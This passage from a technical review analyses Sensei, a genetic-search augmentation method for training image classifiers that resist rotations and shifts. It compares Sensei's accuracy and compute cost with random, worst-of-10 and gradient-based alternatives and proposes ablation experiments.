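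Sensei also has diminishing returns as the number of candidates grows. Increasing it from five to ten added about 2 to 3 points, while increasing it from ten to thirty added 0.7 points on traffic signs, 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Gao and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 candidates. A larger population may also let more vectors survive as parents, so these gains could come from greater variety as well as from a more thorough search in each epoch.

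### Accuracy on unchanged images and the comparison with mixup

A more robust network is less useful if it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues checked for this by comparing Sensei with training on the original images and with mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of images and their labels. If mixup combines 70 per cent of a stop sign with 30 per cent of a speed-limit sign, the network should give the two labels probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent.

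| Images | Original images, ordinary accuracy | Mixup, ordinary accuracy | Sensei, ordinary accuracy | Mixup, robust accuracy | Sensei, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 96.65 | 97.24 | 97.43 | 1.72 | 88.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.77 | 92.95 | 89.53 | 1.69 | 79.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.98 | 92.45 | 90.93 | 1.69 | 70.70 |
| Faces | 85.40 | 89.51 | 88.30 | 30.23 | 81.75 |
| House numbers | 93.40 | 95.94 | 94.60 | 0.25 | 80.20 |

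Sensei raised ordinary accuracy on four datasets but lowered it by more than 3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The clothes in Fashion-MNIST are nearly all upright and centred, so learning to recognise tilted ones may use up capacity without improving ordinary accuracy. The gains on the other four datasets may come from augmentation in general, because Gao and colleagues compare Sensei with networks trained without augmentation, an easy baseline to beat, and give no ordinary accuracy for random augmentation or worst-of-10.

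Mixup had higher ordinary accuracy than Sensei on every collection except traffic signs, but its robust accuracy was about as low as that of ordinary training, so better ordinary accuracy doesn't bring robustness to rotations and shifts. This comparison is weak evidence about guided search, because training with mixup doesn't include rotated images. Random augmentation does include them, and it reached an average robust accuracy of 65.75 per cent without any search.

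Mixup also shows why a search that finds few failures is weak evidence of robustness. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *Aster* (2023), found that existing fuzzers often find no misclassified variant of an image when the network has trained with mixup. Their tool first alters each starting image slightly, using the directions towards the images that mixup paired with it during training. From these altered images, loss-guided fuzzers found 166 per cent more failures and coverage-guided fuzzers found 110 per cent more. The networks were the same, so the fuzzers had missed errors earlier partly because their search was weak. Wang and colleagues studied small pixel changes, but a weak search can also make a network look robust to rotations.

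### Does Sensei find higher losses?

The plots of training loss are the only direct evidence from Gao and colleagues that Sensei finds harder variants than worst-of-10. Each curve comes from a different network, and Sensei's networks ended up more robust. A more robust network should usually have a lower loss on a given variant, so if Sensei's losses were still higher, its variants were probably harder by more than the plots suggest. But the plots show only two of the 15 networks, and training loss can also stay high because a network is slow to fit its training images.

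Volpi and Murino give cleaner evidence that evolution can beat random sampling, because they ran both searches against the same trained networks. But their genetic algorithm could run for many generations while the network stayed fixed. Sensei runs only one generation per epoch, and by the time it searches again, the network has already trained on what it last found. A search that is efficient on a fixed network may therefore have little advantage over random sampling on one that is still learning.

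Dong and colleagues complain that studies of evolutionary attacks change several things at once. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to the comparison with worst-of-10. Gao and colleagues kept the transformation vectors, the loss score and the number of candidates the same. The remaining differences are all in the search itself, but none of their experiments removes them one at a time. Restarting the population every epoch, for instance, would show how much carrying it over contributes.

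Gao and colleagues also didn't train any networks on variants found with gradients. They rule gradients out because Engstrom and colleagues had shown that gradient attacks do badly on rotations. But a weak attack can still be useful in training, as Yang and colleagues found with spatial PGD.

Gao and colleagues roughly compared Sensei with Yang and colleagues' penalty on CIFAR-10, using a similar network and the same two transformations, rotation and translation. Sensei reduced the error rate by 23.5 per cent relative to worst-of-10. The penalty had reduced it by 21.9 per cent in Yang and colleagues' own experiment, which matches their best result for worst-of-10 with the penalty. Their best result for spatial PGD with the penalty was 78.93 per cent robust accuracy, which reduces the error rate by about 27 per cent from the same baseline of 71.17 per cent robust accuracy. Sensei's reduction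 is smaller than that, though the experiments used different software and the penalty helps whichever search supplies the variants. Gao and colleagues suggest combining the penalty with Sensei, which would show whether a better search still helps when the network also learns to give consistent predictions.

### Does training on higher losses make a network more robust?

On every network, Sensei produced the most robust models, followed by worst-of-10 and then random augmentation. One would expect this order if harder variants made better training examples, but the results with neuron coverage complicate that explanation. Worst-of-10 chooses the variant with the highest loss among its ten draws, while Sensei ignores loss when it uses coverage as its fitness. If high loss mattered most, worst-of-10 should have done better than this version of Sensei.

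With neuron coverage instead of loss as its fitness, Sensei produced more robust models than worst-of-10 on all five collections with three transformations. Its lead was 1.1 points on traffic signs and between 4.1 and 4.7 points on the others. On average, this was about four-fifths of its lead with loss.

Coverage and loss may favour the same variants, or the advantage may come from something that both versions of Sensei have and worst-of-10 lacks, such as a population that carries over.

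Repeated selection could, for example, push the populations towards the ends of the allowed ranges, where images differ most from the originals. The networks would then train mainly on strong rotations and shifts, which are likely to cause many of the failures in the robust accuracy test. A developer could get the same effect without a genetic algorithm by drawing random vectors mostly from the outer parts of the ranges. Engstrom and colleagues did something similar by widening the training ranges for worst-of-10. This raised robust accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 2.5 points on ImageNet, so stronger transformations don't always help.

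Some of the highest losses may also come from variants that no longer match their labels. If such variants also appear in the test, training on them could raise measured robust accuracy by teaching the network to repeat the original label. To rule this out, people would need to look at a sample of the variants each search selected.

### Why evolution and random search tied on handwritten digits

Volpi and Murino's digit networks were equally robust whether their training variants came from evolutionary or random search. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the apparent conflict with Sensei's consistent lead.

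The digit networks had little room for improvement, since they were nearly 98 per cent accurate under attack with either search. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, worst-of-10 still failed on a quarter of the images. Sensei's lead there was smaller where worst-of-10 did well, averaging 3.4 points on the six networks where worst-of-10 exceeded 80 per cent accuracy and 5.3 points on the other nine.

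Volpi and Murino also searched for one combination of transformations to apply to all images. A combination that does moderate damage to many images can score well, so there may be many near-equivalent solutions, and random search needs to find only one. Sensei looks for the worst variant of each image separately. A rotation that fools the network on one photograph may be harmless on most others, so an average over 1,000 images would hide it. Hard vectors for a single image can therefore be rarer, which favours guided search.

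The size of the search space probably matters less than it seems, because a large space makes random search inefficient only if good solutions are rare in it. In Volpi and Murino's digit experiment, evolutionary and random search tied even with about 9.4 million possible combinations. Evolutionary search did better on CIFAR-10, where the combinations were longer, but the images were also harder, which could explain the lead. Doubling the number of transformations didn't increase the share of failures that Sensei removed.

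The experiments also differ in whether each method keeps the hard variants it finds. In Volpi and Murino's experiments, both did, because every combination found by either search stayed in the training set. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, only Sensei did. Evolution's advantage may therefore come mostly from keeping hard variants and less from crossover and mutation. This would fit the tie on digits, but not ACCEL's maze results, where editing stored levels clearly beat storing random ones. The maze results may differ because mazes, unlike rotations, can keep getting harder.

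### Changes that the search did not cover

Gao and colleagues trained and tested on the same transformations within the same ranges. The test images were new, so the results show that Sensei's robustness extends to unfamiliar photographs, but not that it extends to other transformations or wider ranges. Gao and colleagues mention snow and fog as conditions a self-driving car must handle, but they tested neither, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources of variation.

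Gao and colleagues also don't state how many variants of each test image a network had to classify correctly. The example test command in their released code specifies a training method, a collection and a network, but no number of variants. The test does seem severe, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks averaged only 1.4 per cent with three transformations, compared with 2.8 per cent in Engstrom and colleagues' test of 775 variants. But without knowing how many variants were used and how they were chosen, other researchers can't directly compare their results with Sensei's.

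Robust accuracy is also a strange measure of robustness to natural changes, because it counts an image with one failing variant the same as an image with hundreds. Suppose a test uses 775 variants per image, and better training fixes 5 per cent of the images, each of which had only one failing variant. Robust accuracy rises by 5 points, but the chance of an error on a randomly chosen variant falls by only 0.006 percentage points. Sensei's gains may not be this lopsided, but Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy on random variants, so we can't tell how many fewer mistakes the model would make on photos taken from random angles.

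Other experiments suggest that robustness to familiar changes may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In ActiveAugment, guided choice had a smaller advantage on transformations that the network hadn't trained on. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares an ordinary ImageNet network with one trained against small pixel changes and one trained with GAT, which extends adversarial training to combinations of rotation, colour and pixel changes. As the attacks combined more of these changes, the ordinary network's failure rate on images it had originally classified correctly rose from 34.3 to 100 per cent, and the pixel-trained network's rose from 39.9 to 95.5 per cent. The pixel-trained network did worse than the ordinary one under every attack except the strongest. The GAT network's failure rate was much lower, rising from 17.7 to 80.3 per cent, but it had trained on the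 kinds of changes that the attacks used.

Two other uses of genetic augmentation offer some support for Sensei's approach. In *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, researchers at Fujitsu tested augmentation on the company's own images of graphical user interfaces, for image classification and object detection. The genetic method gave a more robust classifier than two random methods, so its advantage isn't limited to public collections of photographs. However, the study reports this advantage only for classification. Three of Sensei's four developers also worked at Fujitsu, one as an intern. In interviews, developers said they wanted augmentation that didn't slow training and that they could extend to other tasks.

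IGAff (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve affine transformations, such as rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing. According to Dong and colleagues, it adds the resulting images to the training data. Only a direct comparison could show whether it gives more robust models than worst-of-k for the same effort. An independent replication of the Sensei experiment would be more valuable than another new method.

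### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would change one part of the search at a time. The methods in the next table all use the same images, networks and training schedule. Each uses the equivalent of ten extra forward passes per image per epoch, counting a backward pass as two.

| Method | Candidates for each image | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
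| Worst-of-10 | Ten random vectors | How well does random search do? |
| Memory only | The last epoch's hardest vector and nine random ones | Is it enough to remember one vector? |
| Mutation only | Ten mutated copies of stored vectors | Does crossover help? |
| Sensei | Ten children from crossover and mutation | How well does the full method do? |
| Swapped memory | Ten children of another image's population | Does each image need its own population? |
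| Restarted evolution | Five random vectors, then five children of the best two | Does evolution help without carry-over? |
| Strong random variants | Ten vectors from the outer half of each range | Are strong transformations enough? |
| Spatial PGD | Three gradient steps from a random vector | Do gradients work as well? |

An especially informative test would be to run Sensei with each image inheriting a population from a different image. If Sensei did equally well, the populations would have to contain vectors that are hard for images in general, and one shared list could replace thousands of separate populations. If Sensei lost its advantage, the populations would have to contain information specific to each image.

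The comparison should also include plain random augmentation trained for more epochs. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and evaluating ten candidates adds ten more, for a total of 13. Random augmentation could therefore train for about 4.3 times as many epochs with the same computation. Gao and colleagues didn't give it these extra epochs, so their results don't compare it with Sensei at equal computation.

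The researchers could compare the strength of the searches by saving a network after every epoch of one training run and running each search on the same sequence of saved networks. Differences in loss would then come only from the search. This setup favors methods with a memory if the saved networks trained on another method's variants, because that training doesn't target the weaknesses that the methods with a memory find. The researchers should therefore repeat the test on networks saved during worst-of-10 training and during Sensei training. Sensei's carry-over is useful in practice only if it still finds higher losses on networks that have been training on the variants Sensei found.

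Each method should run with 5, 10, 20 and 40 forward passes per image for the search. Dong and colleagues distinguish between comparing results at a fixed budget and comparing the budget needed to reach a fixed target, and both comparisons are useful here. For example, one method might be 2 points more robust with ten passes, while another might need twice as many passes to reach 70 per cent robustness. The experiment should also include sets of three, six and ten transformations, to test whether guided search gains an advantage as the vectors get longer.

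Researchers should test all the networks on the same published list of variants, chosen without using any of the training methods. They should report average accuracy over these variants alongside robust accuracy. They should also run every search method against every trained network, since a network may be robust to variants found by the method used in its training and still fail on those found by another.

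The held-out tests should use changes that were absent from training. Rotations between 30 and 40 degrees would test slightly stronger versions of a familiar change. Training only on geometric transformations and testing on brightness and contrast, and then the reverse, would test transfer between different kinds of change. Fog, snow and blur would be closer to the conditions that motivated Sensei, and real photographs of tilted or badly lit objects would be closer still. For each method, people should also label a sample of the hardest variants without seeing the original labels. If their labels match the originals less often for Sensei than for worst-of-10, some of Sensei's extra loss comes from bad training examples.

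Five training runs per method would probably be enough to detect a difference of one point. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.3. Detecting half a point with the same confidence would take about 20 runs per method. CIFAR-10 with six transformations and ten forward passes is a sensible starting point, since worst-of-10 still failed on nearly half the images there in Gao and colleagues' tests. Running the eight methods and the longer random augmentation five times each would take 45 training runs per network.

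## What the search costs

Every method in this comparison runs variants through the network, so counting forward passes is a convenient way to estimate how much compute each method needs before training. Measured times also include the work that this count leaves out.

### Counting forward and backward passes

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Epoch AI's article *backward forward FLOP ratio* derives this layer by layer. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights once. In a backward pass, it does two multiplications of about the same size, one to compute the gradient for its own weights and one to compute the gradient passed to the previous layer. The first layer can skip the second multiplication. The ratio can range from 1 to 3, but it is close to 2 for deep networks trained on large batches of images.

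Let $b$ be the price of a backward pass, measured in forward passes. An ordinary training step costs $1+b$, and trying $k$ candidates first adds $k$ forward passes, so training takes

$$\frac{1+b+k}{1+b}$$

times as much computation as ordinary training. The table sets $b=2$ and gives the cost per image per epoch.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes | Multiple of ordinary training |
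|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Genetic search, population of 10 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 4.3 |
| Grid of 775 variants | 776 | 1 | 778 | 259 |
| One gradient step | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Gradient reuse, eight repetitions | 8 | 8 | 24 | 1, with an eighth of the epochs |

Worst-of-10 and Sensei's genetic search run in about the same time because crossover and mutation only change a few numbers, which takes almost no time compared with a forward pass. Sensei doesn't try more candidates, so its higher robust accuracy must come from better ones.

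The table's compute figure for PGD is slightly too high. An attack on the pixels doesn't need the gradients for the weights, so software that skips them can do the backward pass with about as much compute as one forward pass. Seven-step PGD would then take 5.7 times as much compute as ordinary training instead of 8 times.

### Measured times

Engstrom and colleagues say worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as much compute as ordinary training. This seems to be an estimate, because they explain it by comparing ten forward passes and one backward pass with one of each in ordinary training. The ratio is 5.5 if forward and backward passes take the same compute, but 4 if a backward pass takes twice as much.

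Gao and colleagues timed Sensei without skipping by setting Sensei-SA's loss threshold to zero. Training took 5.6 times as long as ordinary training on a traffic-sign network, 5.8 times on a CIFAR-10 network and 6.03 times on a Fashion-MNIST network. The formula gives these figures if $b$ is between 1.0 and 1.2. Backward passes may have been that fast on their hardware, or the search may have spent time on more than its forward passes.

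Training time grew faster with population size than the count predicts. By the count, increasing the population from 3 to 30 should make training take 5.5 times as long, or 6.4 times if $b$ is 1. On the three networks, it took 8.5 to 9.9 times as long, almost in proportion to the number of candidates. Either each candidate took longer than a forward pass, or the timings left out much of the ordinary training step. Preparing the images and moving them to the graphics processor (GPU) could account for the extra time.

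For gradient methods, the count is closer to the measured times. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 training took 780 minutes ordinarily, 785 with gradient reuse and eight repetitions, and 5,418 with seven-step PGD, about seven times the ordinary figure. Zheng and colleagues, who carry pixel perturbations from one epoch to the next, report a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, with 55 minutes for ordinary training and 2,027 for ten-step PGD. The attack took 1,813 of those 2,027 minutes. Training steps took the other 214, about four times as long as all of ordinary training, presumably because the adversarial run had more epochs. In both experiments, one PGD step took about 85 per cent as long as a training step.

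Carrying perturbations over saved a lot of time. With one gradient step per epoch, Zheng and colleagues trained a network in 134 minutes, 15 times faster than ten-step PGD, and its accuracy under attack was 51 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for PGD. A factor of about five came from taking one step instead of ten rather than from carry-over, since their method took 690 minutes with ten steps per epoch. Sensei has so far saved less. It needed about half as many candidates as worst-of-10 for similar robustness, which reduced the number of forward passes from 13 to 8.

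A faster training schedule can save more time than a faster search. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the weight updates during training and used lower-precision arithmetic. With these changes, seven-step PGD took 69 minutes on CIFAR-10, gradient reuse took 21 and a single gradient step from a random start took 12. Accuracy under attack was 51 per cent with PGD and 46 per cent with the other two. The 785 minutes for gradient reuse came from a different network, so the schedule doesn't explain the whole reduction to 21. Gradient reuse also took longer than the single-step method, although it adds almost no time to each update. A count per epoch can't predict this because it leaves out how many epochs a method needs. Researchers still use gradient reuse to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

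### When image transformation takes extra time

Gao and colleagues left image transformation out of their timings because the CPU transforms images while the GPU trains the network. The two can overlap even in Sensei, because an image's next children depend only on the losses from the previous epoch, so the CPU has most of an epoch to render them.

But the CPU also has to render enough images per second. In ordinary training, it renders one image for every three forward passes' worth of GPU work. With ten candidates, it has to render ten images for every 13 passes' worth, or 2.3 times the ordinary rate.

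In some systems, the CPUs can't prepare data as fast as the GPUs can process it, even in ordinary training. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool that models machine-learning hardware, gives an example in which eight GPUs could process about 58,000 images per second, but 64 CPU workers could prepare only 54,400. If each of ten variants needed the full preparation, training on that system would take ten times as long instead of 4.3 times. The slowdown would be smaller if each worker decoded an image file once and reused the result for all ten variants.

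In *MinatoLoader* (2025), researchers trained an image-segmentation network with 12 CPU workers and found that GPU use averaged only 57.4 per cent, partly because one slow image could delay its whole batch. *DataHelix* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in training on several kinds of media, where preparation time varies greatly between samples.

Leaving out transformation time is therefore safest with small images, simple transformations and large networks. It is riskier with large photographs, simulated weather or a small network with fast forward passes. A developer can move the transformations to the GPU, but they then take GPU time away from training and should be counted. The problem affects Sensei and worst-of-10 equally. PGD on pixels largely avoids it, because applying a perturbation takes only an addition.

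Fuzzing a finished model can also take time that a count of passes doesn't include. On CIFAR-100, Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzing run took about two hours when guided by latent space class dispersion and six and a half days when guided by k-multisection coverage, mostly because k-multisection coverage required checking 1,500 sections for each neuron. But a tester spends this time once per round of fuzzing, not in every training epoch.

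### What skipping images saves

Sensei-SA saves time by not searching for variants of images that the network already handles well. The next table gives average training times in minutes and the percentage of time saved relative to worst-of-10, both as Gao and colleagues reported it and as calculated from their minutes. The last column gives the loss of robust accuracy relative to full Sensei.

| Images | Worst-of-10 | Sensei | Sensei-SA | Saving as printed | Saving recomputed | Accuracy lost, points |
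|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 18.4 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 36% | 35.3% | 2.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28.2 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 21% | 25.9% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | 158 | 120 | 34% | 37.5% | 1.30 |
| Faces | 946 | 962 | 952 | −1% | −0.6% | 0.66 |
| House numbers | 58.8 | 58.9 | 51.5 | 13% | 12.4% | 0.55 |

Gao and colleagues may have computed a percentage for each network and then averaged the percentages, which can give a different result from averaging the minutes first. Weighted by the number of networks in each collection, the printed savings average 24.5 per cent and the recomputed savings average 26 per cent, so both support the paper's headline figure of 25 per cent less training time.

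The saving in total computing time is smaller. Training all 15 networks once took only about 12 per cent less time with Sensei-SA than with worst-of-10, because each face network took almost 16 hours and skipping saved no time on those networks.

Sensei and worst-of-10 took nearly the same time on four of the five datasets, as expected, since both try ten candidates. On CIFAR-10, Sensei was 18 per cent faster, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why. Comparing Sensei-SA with Sensei avoids this anomaly and isolates the effect of skipping. Skipping cut training time by 37 per cent on traffic signs, 29 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, 24 per cent on CIFAR-10, 13 per cent on house numbers and 1 per cent on faces. It also lowered most networks' robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

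A higher loss threshold lets Sensei-SA skip more images. Gao and colleagues tried six thresholds on one network from each of three collections. Each cell in the next table gives robust accuracy, then training time as a multiple of ordinary training time.

| Loss threshold | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.9 / 5.6 | 67.6 / 5.8 | 78.0 / 6.03 |
| 0.00001 | 86.9 / 3.25 | 66.6 / 4.76 | 78.3 / 5.78 |
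| 0.0001 | 86.9 / 3.13 | 65.8 / 4.69 | 78.2 / 5.56 |
| 0.001 | 85.7 / 2.97 | 63.5 / 4.06 | 78.3 / 5.18 |
| 0.01 | 84.3 / 2.69 | 59.9 / 3.17 | 77.9 / 4.69 |
| 0.1 | 82.5 / 1.79 | 51.7 / 1.34 | 76.9 / 2.97 |

On traffic signs, the smallest threshold above zero cut training time by 42 per cent with no loss of accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold of 0.1 halved training time and lowered accuracy by only about a point. CIFAR-10 was much more sensitive to the threshold.

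At a loose threshold of 0.1, the search on CIFAR-10 had probably almost stopped. A skipped image still needs one forward pass for the check, plus training that takes as long as three forward passes. By this count, training takes at least 1.33 times as long as ordinary training even if every image is skipped, and the measured figure was 1.34. The resulting network was also less robust than one trained with plain random augmentation and no search, which reached 56.7 per cent in the main comparison. The loose threshold may have reduced robustness because the network kept training on the same stored version of each skipped image.

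Developers can also save time by using a smaller population. Reducing it from ten to five cut training time by about half on the same three networks. The next table compares this with the threshold that came closest to halving the time.

| Network | Five candidates: time left, accuracy lost | Skipping: time left, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 54%, 2.6 points | 48%, 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 46%, 2.2 points | 55%, 7.7 points |
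| Fashion-MNIST | 47%, 1.9 points | 49%, 1.1 points |

On CIFAR-10, trying fewer candidates for every image was clearly better than skipping some images. The two options performed similarly on the other networks. A developer could also combine a slightly smaller population with a strict threshold.

### Storing candidates between epochs

Carry-over takes memory as well as time, but transformation vectors are small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Storing ten vectors of six numbers for each, at four bytes per number, takes

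$$50{,}000\times10\times6\times4=12{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes},$$

or 12 megabytes. One pixel perturbation for each image has 3,072 numbers and takes

$$50{,}000\times3{,}072\times4=614{,}400{,}000\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 614 megabytes. A whole population of vectors therefore takes about a fiftieth of the space of a single perturbation. Zheng and colleagues need somewhat more space, because they add a border of four pixels around each image so that a stored perturbation can follow random crops. Each perturbation then has 4,800 numbers, and the full set takes 960 megabytes.

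The difference matters more for larger images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224 by 224 pixels, storing one perturbation per image would take about 770 gigabytes. Storing ten vectors per image would take about 307 megabytes, because a vector's size doesn't depend on the image's size. If each pixel change were rounded to a whole brightness level, it would fit in one byte, but the ImageNet perturbations would still take over 190 gigabytes.

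*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) says that stored perturbations add no overhead beyond this extra memory, because reusing them takes no additional gradient computation. Sensei's vectors are small enough that storage is no reason to avoid carrying them over.

### Large models and slow simulators

A larger network needs more compute for every pass, but the ratio between forward and backward passes stays the same. Trying ten candidates still multiplies the compute by about 4.3 if each score takes one forward pass. The same holds for language models when the score is the loss on a known answer. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) notes that a reward model, which scores a finished answer in one forward pass, takes a negligible share of the time in a training step.

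The search takes more compute when the model has to write an answer before a candidate can be scored. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token normally takes another forward pass. Even without the search, writing answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements of roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent of each training step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a model trained on code and 91 per cent for one trained on mathematics, with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95 per cent.

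Searching for hard prompts could make training steps several times longer. In the longer stage of reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a typical step for the 8-billion-parameter model took 462 seconds, including 373 spent generating answers. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers. If a search tried ten versions of every prompt and trained only on the answers to the hardest one, the step would therefore take about $10\times373+89=3{,}819$ seconds, 8.3 times as long as before. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a single round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so on the same assumption the search would bring each step to hours.

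Better guidance therefore saves more when each candidate takes more compute. A search that needs five candidates instead of ten saves 38 per cent of the total compute on images, and would save 49 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. But a search for hard prompts may also select those with the longest answers. Answers from the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* averaged about 3,700 tokens, yet a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Including running time in the fitness score could help, much as AFL generates more mutations from seeds that run fast.

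Slow simulators similarly increase the computation needed. Suppose a simulated drive takes 60 seconds and training on the result takes one second. Ordinary training then takes 61 seconds per drive, while simulating ten drives and training on the hardest takes 601 seconds, almost ten times as long. Running the drives on ten machines at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

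Discarding old candidates is also more wasteful with a simulator. Sensei can rescore a parent with one forward pass, but a simulator would have to run another full drive. A search could keep old scores for longer and recompute only those that look important, at the risk of training on drives that the agent has already mastered. It could also test candidates first in a faster, less detailed simulator, as long as the same drives are hard in both.
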